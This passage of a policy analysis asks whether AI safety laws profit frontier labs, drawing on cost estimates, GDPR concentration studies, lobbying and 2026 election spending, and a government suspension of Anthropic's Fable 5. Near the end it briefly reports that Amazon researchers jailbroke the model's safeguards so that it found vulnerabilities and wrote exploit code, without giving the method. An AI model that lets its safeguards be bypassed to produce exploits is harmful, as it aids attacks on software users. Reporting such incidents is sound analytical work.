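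The EU's rules for high-risk systems also apply to a wide range of companies. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts the maximum cost for all providers together at €100 million to €500 million a year, plus around €100 million for verification. Those figures assume official technical standards are available. Without them, the Commission expects costs to be 34 per cent higher, which would add €68 million to €204 million a year. It based that percentage on a survey with 44 responses, in which two-fifths of those who answered the question gave no figure.

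In the same month, the Commission proposed extending some of the act's concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones. Eunews (2025) reports that the change, which includes simpler technical documents, should save at least €225 million a year. Such concessions make it harder for large companies to gain from their smaller competitors' compliance costs.

### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

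Cost estimates don't show whether customers move to larger suppliers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies collect and share personal data, provides better evidence. Regulators could enforce the GDPR from 25 May 2018.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. A visitor's browser usually contacts these suppliers directly, so software can detect which ones a website uses. They scanned 27,303 popular websites up to 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France. The first scan was just before the deadline.

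One week after the deadline, the average website had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4, or about 15 per cent. Three-quarters of the fall happened within a couple of days of the deadline. Market concentration rose by 17 per cent on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. It rose by 25 per cent in advertising, where regulators were most critical. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competing one, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time.

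Google's share of all links between websites and suppliers rose from 28.8 to 31.9 per cent, and Facebook's from 3.4 to 3.6 per cent. Without these two companies, concentration would have fallen by 6 per cent. But both also lost customers, as the share of websites using Facebook's services fell from 49.8 to 45 per cent and the share using Google's advertising platform fell from 62.8 to 57.2 per cent. In the formula's terms, they won business relative to their rivals while demand for the whole market fell. The study measured links rather than prices or profits, so it doesn't show whether they gained overall.

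By the end of 2018 the average number of suppliers and overall concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, though advertising was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues trust the change over the first week more than the later figures, because they had no group of unaffected websites for comparison and the use of such suppliers had been growing for years. Enforcement was also weak, since no regulator fined companies in this industry until the end of 2020.

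A second study, *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. It also found that concentration rose after the law took effect and that most suppliers lost market share. Even websites with audiences outside the EU, which did not have to comply, reduced their connections to suppliers.

Vendors of privacy-compliance tools did well without being large. Websites' use of them more than doubled by the end of 2018, although few websites used them.

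### How far the evidence applies to AI

The GDPR held websites responsible for how they shared visitors' data with suppliers, which gave them a legal reason to prefer suppliers they trusted. Johnson and colleagues found that supplier concentration rose by the same number of points whether or not a website used a consent tool. This suggests that websites' own choices mattered more than the effect some economists had expected, in which large companies benefit because users more readily give them consent. A bank choosing an AI model for lending decisions may likewise prefer a developer it trusts if the bank is liable for mistakes. SB 53 imposes no duties on businesses that merely use a model, so it gives them much less reason to abandon a small developer.

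Size exemptions further weaken the comparison with the GDPR. The GDPR has no revenue threshold like the one in SB 53, so it applied to small advertising companies as well as Google. Small AI developers may avoid the most expensive duties.

The incentive created by GDPR's fines probably does carry over to the AI Act. GDPR fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, even if it earns almost nothing in Europe. Websites with only a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many suppliers as those with mostly European visitors, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that the fines were the reason. The AI Act's fines for general-purpose models are also based on worldwide turnover, at up to 3 per cent. A developer with few European customers would therefore have the most to gain by leaving Europe, and any company that stayed could take over those customers. SB 53 caps its fines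 at a fixed sum, so they give companies no comparable reason to leave California.

The markets also started with different numbers of suppliers. The GDPR study counted 165 in advertising, whereas few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. Training is expensive but each extra customer costs little to serve, so the average cost falls as sales grow. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, where a small developer would find it harder to absorb a cost that rises with every use.

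Frontier AI could therefore become more concentrated with or without safety laws. The Future Society estimates that building a model at 10²⁶ operations costs about €2 billion, and that compliance adds €1.4 million. A laboratory that gives up at that scale is more likely to do so because of the price of chips than because of compliance costs.

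## Check the estimate against what firms do and how markets react

One way to test an estimate of who gains from a rule is to look at what companies do, since they know their own costs and plans better than outsiders do. If a lab fights a rule it was expected to profit from, the estimate may have missed something, such as a delay to the lab's next release. But the lab may also have misjudged its interests or be acting on principle, so a mismatch is only a reason to recheck the estimate.

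### How costly is the evidence to fake?

A company that wants a weak law may have good reasons to sound as if it wants a strong one, so evidence that is harder to fake deserves more weight. The table lists the evidence roughly from easiest to hardest to fake.

| Evidence | Cost of faking it | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Almost nothing | The position a company wants people to associate with it | Whether it would accept a particular clause |
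| Trade association membership | A fee, which also buys other services | Which groups it is willing to fund | Its view of any one bill |
| Formal comments to regulators | Some, since critics can quote them later | Which clauses it wants to change | What it asks for in private |
| Lobbying reports | The price of the lobbying | How much it spends, and on which bills | Usually, which side it took |
| Amendments requested in private | High, since legislators may agree | Which clauses matter most to it | Little to outsiders, who seldom see the requests |
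| Campaign money | Often millions of dollars | How much the donor cares who wins | Which policy the donor is paying for |
| Share prices | Losses for investors who guess wrong | What investors expect a rule to do to profits | Small effects, or effects on private companies |

Private requests rank high as evidence because a company might get what it asks for, so a lab that wanted a high threshold would be foolish to ask for a low one. Outsiders sometimes see these requests when a draft leaks or circulates widely, as happened with Anthropic's proposed federal bill.

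Trade association membership is harder to interpret because companies join for many reasons, and their dues may fund lobbying they dislike. Leaving an association, as Anthropic has done, is better evidence because the company gives up the group's other benefits.

Expensive evidence isn't always precise, so it helps to have cheaper evidence too. A $25 million donation proves that the donor cares about something, but a firm may name the exact clause it cares about in a comment letter that took a lawyer two days to write.

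American lobbying reports are reliable but vague evidence. Companies that lobby Congress must report their spending every quarter and list the bills and subjects they discussed, but they seldom have to disclose which side they took. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR story, cites a count by the nonprofit Issue One that OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million in 2025 on lobbying of all kinds, not only on AI. In the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $1.56 million, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, nearly double. Those figures don't show whether either company wanted stricter rules.

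### Who paid for the AI campaigns of 2026

The American midterm elections of November 2026 provide more evidence. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they name their donors and don't coordinate with candidates. Nonprofits known as 501(c)(4)s don't have to name their donors, but electing candidates can't be their main activity.

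AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards.

Election filings collected in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* show that the network had raised $80.8 million by late November. About 93 per cent came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. The network spent $37.3 million for or against candidates, not counting other costs and transfers such as $3 million for a state committee in Florida. Stan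 reports that it had just over $20 million left.

In the spring, Leading the Future announced a much larger total of more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Such totals may include money for an affiliated nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors, and promises that donors later break. The network had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, but they never gave the second $25 million, according to Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that the couple had no plans to give more.

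Public First's three super PACs had spent $23.3 million by late October, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Much of that came from their parent nonprofit, Public First Action. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the nonprofit said in June it had raised more than $80 million. Anthropic had given $20 million, at most a quarter of the nonprofit's total. It has since doubled its contribution to $40 million, according to Transformer's *Anthropic*.

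Anthropic told the group not to use its first gift to influence federal elections, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed. Many news reports had assumed the gift would pay for campaign ads. But lawyers usually take the tax rules to mean that such a nonprofit must spend less than half its money on electing candidates, so every dollar of Anthropic's that goes on public education may still let the group spend almost another dollar, from someone else, on elections. It can also be hard to tell education from electioneering. One of the group's ads told voters that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him about AI safeguards, which may count as education.

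The other donors are harder to identify. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million of what the nonprofit passed to super PACs came from undisclosed donors other than Anthropic. Disclosure is also a problem at Leading the Future, which routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke election rules.

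Meta put $65 million of company money into political committees and got $25 million back, according to *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), which cites the New York Times. The American Technology Excellence Project received $45 million and returned $22 million, and a group focused on California received $20 million and returned $3 million. Meta's committees backed candidates of both parties, particularly in states considering AI laws or bans on new data centres. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them.

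### Company money and personal money

News stories often attribute all of this to "OpenAI" or "Anthropic", but the filings and company statements give a different picture:

| Donor | Whose money | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Company | $40 million after refunds | Its own political committees |
| Anthropic | Company | $40 million | Public First Action, for uses other than elections |
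| OpenAI | Company | None, by its own account | |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Investors | $50 million | Leading the Future |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Executive and spouse | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Executive | $1 million | Public First |
| Other Anthropic employees | Employees | $4.3 million | About half to Public First |
| Other OpenAI employees | Employees | At least $584,000 | Candidates and groups that favour AI regulation |

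OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. But Nathan Leamer, who runs Leading the Future's affiliated nonprofit, told a reporter in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his work, and he later said that the corporate funders "all have a say", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Leading the Future denied that it or its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed that its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, gave advice when the super PAC was starting up.

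OpenAI's employees mostly gave to the other side. Mission Local examined filings up to June 2026 and found no employee who had matched Brockman's giving, but 16 who had donated to a candidate his super PAC was trying to defeat. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the staff supported the same side, but at OpenAI, judging the company's view by Brockman's donation leads to the opposite conclusion from counting donors on its staff. Neither method shows how much profit a company expects from a rule.

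Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) finds that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million ahead of the midterms. The total is useful for studying the role of money in politics, but it is poor evidence of what "the industry" wants because it combines donors whose groups fought each other in the same election.

### New York's 12th district

That election was the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assembly member who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, entered the race in October 2025 to replace the retiring Jerry Nadler. The district is so strongly Democratic that the primary was likely to decide who got the seat.

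Leading the Future soon began attacking Bores, arguing in an early ad that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". By February 2026 the network had spent $1.1 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm had entered the race with $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

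The sums were far larger by the vote on 23 June. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19 million from AI safety groups supporting Bores and $8 million from Leading the Future opposing him. Other totals differ because they include different groups. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counts only the two main networks and finds $21.3 million. WYSU counts all AI and technology groups and reports more than $29 million. One of the smaller groups, started by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million supporting Bores.

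Micah Lasher, another assembly member, won with 39 per cent of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher told supporters he would not be "taking my cues" from either of the two big AI companies. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

Lasher was already the favourite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to help him, so the result doesn't show that the attacks worked or that the support failed. NPR's reporters thought the advertising mainly made Bores better known.

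The sum spent against Bores is more informative. By the chatbots' estimate, a heavier RAISE Act would have cost one company $1.1 million in its first year. Leading the Future spent more than seven times that to keep Bores, one of the act's authors, out of Congress, where he would have been a junior member. The paperwork for one company under one state law can't explain this. The donors may have feared stricter federal rules, or wanted to protect many companies at once. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, suggested to Rogelberg that both networks were also sending a message to other politicians. Leading the Future's message was that those who push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become targets.

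### What winning candidates don't prove

Super PACs like to advertise their win rates, which they can raise by backing candidates who would win anyway. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how backing favourites improved the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

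The AI networks also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. Just before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican who ran for the Senate in South Carolina and lost. Spending on a safe seat can buy goodwill, but it is little evidence of whether a donor could have changed the result.

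The ads are also a poor guide to what donors want. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes two whose slogans were not about AI. One praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting "MAGA", President Trump's movement, and the other praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

### Event studies

Share prices have an advantage over all this, since investors who misjudge a rule lose money. The difficulty is separating the rule's effect from everything else that moved the price that day. Economists use event studies to do this. They find the date when investors learned the news, use earlier data to estimate how the share normally moves with the market, and subtract that normal movement from what happened:

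**Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)**

Here α is the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move, and β measures how strongly the share's return responds to the market's. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over a few days around the event, then compare the sum with the share's ordinary fluctuations.

Suppose a chipmaker worth $1 trillion has an α of zero and a β of 1.5. On the day a government restricts its exports, the market falls by 1 per cent and the chipmaker's shares fall by 4.5 per cent. The market accounts for 1.5 points of the fall, so the abnormal return is −3 per cent, a loss of $30 billion. Even a loss this large could be chance. If the share's abnormal returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, a move at least this large in either direction would happen on about 13 per cent of ordinary days. To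 be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, the abnormal return would have to be almost 4 per cent, or nearly $40 billion.

Most safety laws would have much smaller effects. A permanent compliance cost of $10 million a year, at a 10 per cent discount rate, has a present value of $100 million, or 0.01 per cent of the value of a $1 trillion company. The 30-day delay in the earlier example, which cost the large lab about $205 million in profit, would be about 0.02 per cent. An event study of one company could not detect either effect. It works better for a rule that closes a large market, as export controls can. Studying many companies together reduces the noise, but the benefit is limited because AI shares often rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the law.

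Several of the most important companies have had no share price to study. In September 2026, Campaign Legal Center described OpenAI and Anthropic as worth nearly $1 trillion each and preparing to sell shares to the public. Private funding rounds are too rare to show how one law changed a company's value. Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company, Alphabet, but Alphabet's shares move mostly for reasons unrelated to frontier safety rules.

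Share prices also move before a law passes, because investors anticipate it. Suppose a law would reduce a company's value by 10 per cent, and investors already think it has an 80 per cent chance of passing. The price will have fallen by 8 per cent before the vote, so passage takes off only about 2 per cent more. A researcher who looked only at the day of the vote would miss most of the effect. Surprises, such as an unexpected veto, are better events to study. Even then, a price rise when a law passes doesn't prove that the law helps the company, because investors may have feared a harsher one.

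### Easy mistakes

A company's silence on a bill doesn't show that it supports the bill. The company may be leaving the work to a trade group, waiting for amendments or unable to agree internally. Similarly, Leading the Future didn't target Lasher as it targeted Bores, although both had sponsored the RAISE Act. The network may have thought that Lasher was less of a threat, or that he would win anyway, and it would be odd to conclude that it liked his views on AI.

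A group's position may also differ from that of some members or funders. Transformer reports that the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, opposed both the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI, in which Andreessen Horowitz invests, endorsed SB 315. Leading the Future, whose largest donors are Andreessen Horowitz's founders, eventually endorsed the RAISE Act.

Support for a law as passed is weak evidence of support for the bill as introduced. According to CNBC, Leading the Future supported the amended RAISE Act but opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger version. Its affiliated nonprofit endorsed SB 315 only after the bill had passed, when opposition could no longer stop it. Anyone using an endorsement as evidence therefore needs to know when it was made and which version of the bill it covered.

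## Frontier labs: when safety law helps them and when it hurts

Critics who say AI companies want safety laws to shut out competitors usually mean the frontier labs. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). Eight months later, the administration Sacks advises forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models.

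### How a leading lab could gain

The leading labs can easily afford to comply with current laws, and they already do much of what those laws require. In the weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A law requiring such tests would mainly burden rivals that skip them.

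It is less clear which rivals this would hold back. Start-ups escape the most expensive duties in California and New York, so a leading lab would have to win customers from companies just above the $500 million revenue threshold. The large lab in the earlier example needed $20 million in extra sales to cover its compliance costs, or about 4 per cent of one such company's revenue. But that company's customers would move only if its models fell behind or it stopped competing.

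A lab can also gain from a rule without hurting its rivals. Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would protect frontier developers from civil liability when someone uses their models to cause a catastrophe, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, according to PPC Land. The victims or the public would bear costs that a court might otherwise have made a lab pay. OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic opposed it and asked legislators to pass a transparency bill with outside audits instead, as Hoodline (2026) reported. Anthropic would probably have benefited from the bill, since the protection would have covered it too.

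### How it could lose

The frontier laws apply to only a few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and not to the software companies that build on their models. But delay matters more to a leading lab than the cost of complying.

In Callander and Li's model, an incumbent may want the regulator to keep a new technology off the market so that it can keep selling the old one. A leading lab is badly placed to profit this way. It has a current product to protect, but it is also the company most likely to have the next one ready, so a rule that stops only the most capable model would probably stop the lab's own.

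### Where the labs stood in 2024 and 2025

The leading labs have disagreed about safety laws since the first big American fight, over California's SB 1047, which suggests that such laws don't reliably favour them. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down models that cost more than $100 million to train, among other duties. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models followed in July 2025.

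| Lab | SB 1047 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it, arguing in a letter to the bill's author that frontier safety was a federal matter and that the bill could drive engineers out of California | Signed |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then wrote to the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Signed |
| Google | Opposed it | Signed, but warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe |
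| Meta | Opposed it, partly because of its open-weight models | Refused, citing legal uncertainty and duties that went beyond the AI Act |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, said California should probably pass it | Signed only the chapter on safety and security |

In its first letter on SB 1047, in July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to drop a planned new regulator and to limit the state's power to act against a developer before any harm had occurred. These specific requests are better evidence of what it wanted than its later, cautious support for the bill. Legislators made many of the changes. Anthropic was friendlier to the bill than OpenAI, Google or Meta, but it still worked to remove the kind of power that could hurt it most. The changes would have helped every developer the bill covered, so they are hard to explain as an attempt to burden competitors.

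Musk's support doesn't fit the usual accusation either, because xAI was then trying to catch up with the leaders. A law that slowed the leaders might have helped xAI, but Musk had also been calling for AI regulation for about a decade. A year later xAI accepted the safety chapter of the EU code and objected to the copyright rules, which suggests the cost of safety work was not its main complaint.

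The labs disagreed less about California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both ended up as transparency laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before the governor signed it. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to the governor asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had signed both, so under its proposal a state law would have added almost nothing to its costs. Meta had refused to sign the code, so it would have needed a federal agreement to get the same treatment. It called SB 53 a positive step after the bill became law. Google and xAI said less about both laws.

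In New York, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark criticised the version of the safety bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 as too broad and a risk to smaller companies. A lab that hoped to burden smaller companies would have had no reason to want that risk removed, but the objection is also popular, and a lab loses nothing by making it. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the weaker version that the governor signed in December.

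The two labs also backed Illinois's SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits from 2028, according to Terms.Law (2026). By July 2026 OpenAI wanted other states to copy the three laws. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argued that matching state laws could create a national standard without Congress. Massachusetts was then considering highly technical reviews, which Lehane said states should leave to federal experts.

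### Two versions of a Massachusetts bill

In Massachusetts, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed different versions of a frontier safety bill within weeks of each other. Anthropic's preferred version required independent tests of models for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports on the findings, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. It also let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply for civil penalties. The version OpenAI endorsed had none of these requirements or enforcement powers.

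*Amendment #166 to H5562*, a proposal in the Massachusetts House, has the same six-month cycle. The evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted documents, assess each catastrophic risk itself, and say whether it disagreed with the developer's assessment. The amendment would cover developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A lab with no product that spends that much would have the same duties as OpenAI, whereas California's law exempts it from the heavier ones. This helps the established labs a little, since their best-funded new competitors would have to bear the compliance costs too.

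The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) goes further. It would require an evaluation at least every 120 days and a yearly audit of whether the developer follows the law and its own framework. The evaluator would also have to assess whether the models could automate AI research and thereby increase the risks, and publish its report within 30 days with limited redactions. The developer could pay the evaluator, but not on terms that depend on the result.

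Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country, as Ryan reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026). OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. In letters to legislators on 18 and 19 August, OpenAI asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois. The letters warned of "fragmented oversight" around the country, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Google objected that nobody had yet set standards for the tests, which would leave companies unsure how to comply, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). The trade associations CCIA and SIIA (2026) had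 practical concerns even about a yearly audit.

The cost of the evaluations doesn't explain this split. If the audit and each evaluation cost $5 million apiece, far more than published estimates for similar work, the total would be about $20 million a year. That is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a lab that takes in $50 billion a year and 4 per cent for one that takes in $500 million. If raising rivals' costs were the main consideration, OpenAI and Google would have had much the same reason as Anthropic to support the Senate text.

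OpenAI told Ryan that the reviews would slow the release of models that help defend against cyberattacks. But the Senate text doesn't require labs to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and the state couldn't use the findings to halt development. Any delay would have to come from the staff time the evaluations take, or from a lab's own reluctance to release a model just before a bad report.

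The reports may matter more. Several times a year, an outsider who had used a lab's best models would tell the public how dangerous they were and where the lab's own account was wrong. A lab that expected to do well could gain customers from a rival that did badly. This would make it a bootlegger, in the sense that it gains from the rule, even if it supported the rule only because it feared a catastrophe.

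The bill may not become law. The Senate put the evaluations into an economic development bill, and the House version of that bill has no AI provisions. Negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to agree on a text since the end of July, and the bill dies if the chambers don't pass one by 5 January, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026).

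### The Fable 5 shutdown

While the states were debating what labs should publish, the federal government took a lab's best product off the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with safeguards to block dangerous requests. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations and which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

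Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a "jailbreak", a way around some of those safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy did so that day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including other labs' models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

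It is hard to see what Amazon would gain from damaging a company it partly owned, and Jassy may not have expected what followed. Fortune (2026) noted that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

On Friday 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5.21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed the government's approval to make either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. This included foreign nationals in the United States, among them many of Anthropic's own employees, because the government treats giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all customers, including Americans,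 from both models. Its older models stayed available.

The flaw may not have been serious. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta and had seen Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted to it. Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities.

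An official told Axios that the government didn't regard other labs' models as national security threats because they had not surpassed the level of Mythos. In effect, the government had set a capability threshold that only Anthropic had crossed. Such a threshold applies first to whichever lab is ahead, while a computing threshold covers every lab that trains a large enough model.

### Who gained while the models were down

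Rivals had 19 days to win Anthropic's customers. For scale, the imaginary lab in the earlier example, whose new model brings in $5 billion a year, would lose about $260 million in sales over 19 days, or $130 million in profit at a 50 per cent margin. There are no public figures on how much business Anthropic lost or who took it.

Anthropic's rivals may not have gained much. Customers could go back to Anthropic's older models instead of changing supplier, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that more than a hundred technology and security executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban. Some were from Google, which competes with Anthropic but has also invested in it. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said nothing in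 public about the dispute, at least in its first week.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy nonprofit, told Bloomberg Government that companies would now compete for political favours instead of customers. If he is right, this kind of power would benefit the labs with the best political connections, regardless of how safe their models are.

The uncertainty may have hurt Anthropic most. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that the risk of the government turning off Anthropic's models at will could interfere with the company's planned share sale.

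### The terms of the return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

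These promises cost Anthropic money that its competitors didn't have to spend. It responded by asking for rules that applied equally to all frontier developers, and it began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Such rules would make its rivals pay for the same safeguards, but Anthropic would also want them if it thought the safeguards were a good idea.

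The shutdown is some evidence against the theory that Anthropic supported regulation to profit from it, since the lab best known for wanting government oversight was the first to lose a product to it. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, thought Anthropic bore some responsibility because it had lobbied the government to take AI's dangers seriously and "the government was listening". A company that only wanted to burden its competitors would have taken a large risk by advertising its own product's dangers.

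But Anthropic had asked for a different kind of law, and it repeated in its statement that evening that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order the worst kind of licensing regime, because it came after the release and wasn't based on formal tests or agreed thresholds. Charlie Bullock told Fortune that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". A licensing law with published tests and deadlines would let a lab plan its releases, so the June losses are a poor guide to what such a law would cost.

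The experience may help explain the federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress by October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. That would make it much harder to shut a model down within hours of a phone call. Labs could also pay evaluators who needed no licence, and Bullock expected those evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

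The draft would even have overridden some state laws on outside evaluation, the kind of rule Anthropic had endorsed in Massachusetts. After safety groups objected, the company said its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Every frontier lab would have gained from these clauses, including those that opposed the Massachusetts bill.

### When a leading lab would be a bootlegger

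The table gives a rough judgement for a lab at or near the frontier that sells closed models, assuming the lab already does most of the safety work that current laws require.

| Rule | Likely effect on the lab's profit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and incident reports | Close to zero | They are cheap, and the smallest rivals are exempt from most of the cost |
| Frequent outside evaluations with public results | A small gain or loss | Mid-sized rivals feel the cost more, but a bad report could drive customers away |
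| Licences for all models above a low computing threshold | A gain if approval is quick | Many smaller rivals would need licences too |
| Power to block only the most capable models | A loss, possibly a large one | The leader reaches the threshold first |
| Sudden orders against one lab | A large loss for the target | Rivals can keep selling |
| A shield from liability for catastrophes | A gain | Other people bear the cost of the harm |
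| A light federal law that overrides stricter state laws | A gain | It replaces heavier duties with lighter ones |

The labs' surest gains in the table come from the liability shield and the light federal law, which reduce their own burdens. A leading lab is therefore more likely to be a bootlegger when it supports a weak safety bill than when it supports a strong one. Critics usually accuse labs of wanting heavy rules that smaller companies can't afford. Low-threshold licensing fits that description, and so might limits on open-weight models, which compete with the labs' own.

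The labs disagree partly because their businesses differ. Meta had open-weight models to protect when it fought SB 1047. Google and Meta earn most of their money from businesses other than selling AI, so they have less to gain from a rule that makes customers trust frontier models. Laws that count affiliates' revenue cover them even if they sell little AI. xAI started late and had less of a lead to defend.

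None of this distinguishes OpenAI from Anthropic. Both earn most of their revenue by selling closed models, and they have similar valuations. Yet only OpenAI supported the Illinois shield, which would have protected both companies, and only Anthropic supported the Massachusetts evaluations, which would have cost both about the same. They may disagree about how great the danger is, or about how well they would do in an independent evaluation. Anthropic has also built its reputation on supporting safety laws, so opposing one may hurt its standing with customers and staff more than it would hurt OpenAI's.

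## Open-weight developers and their closed competitors

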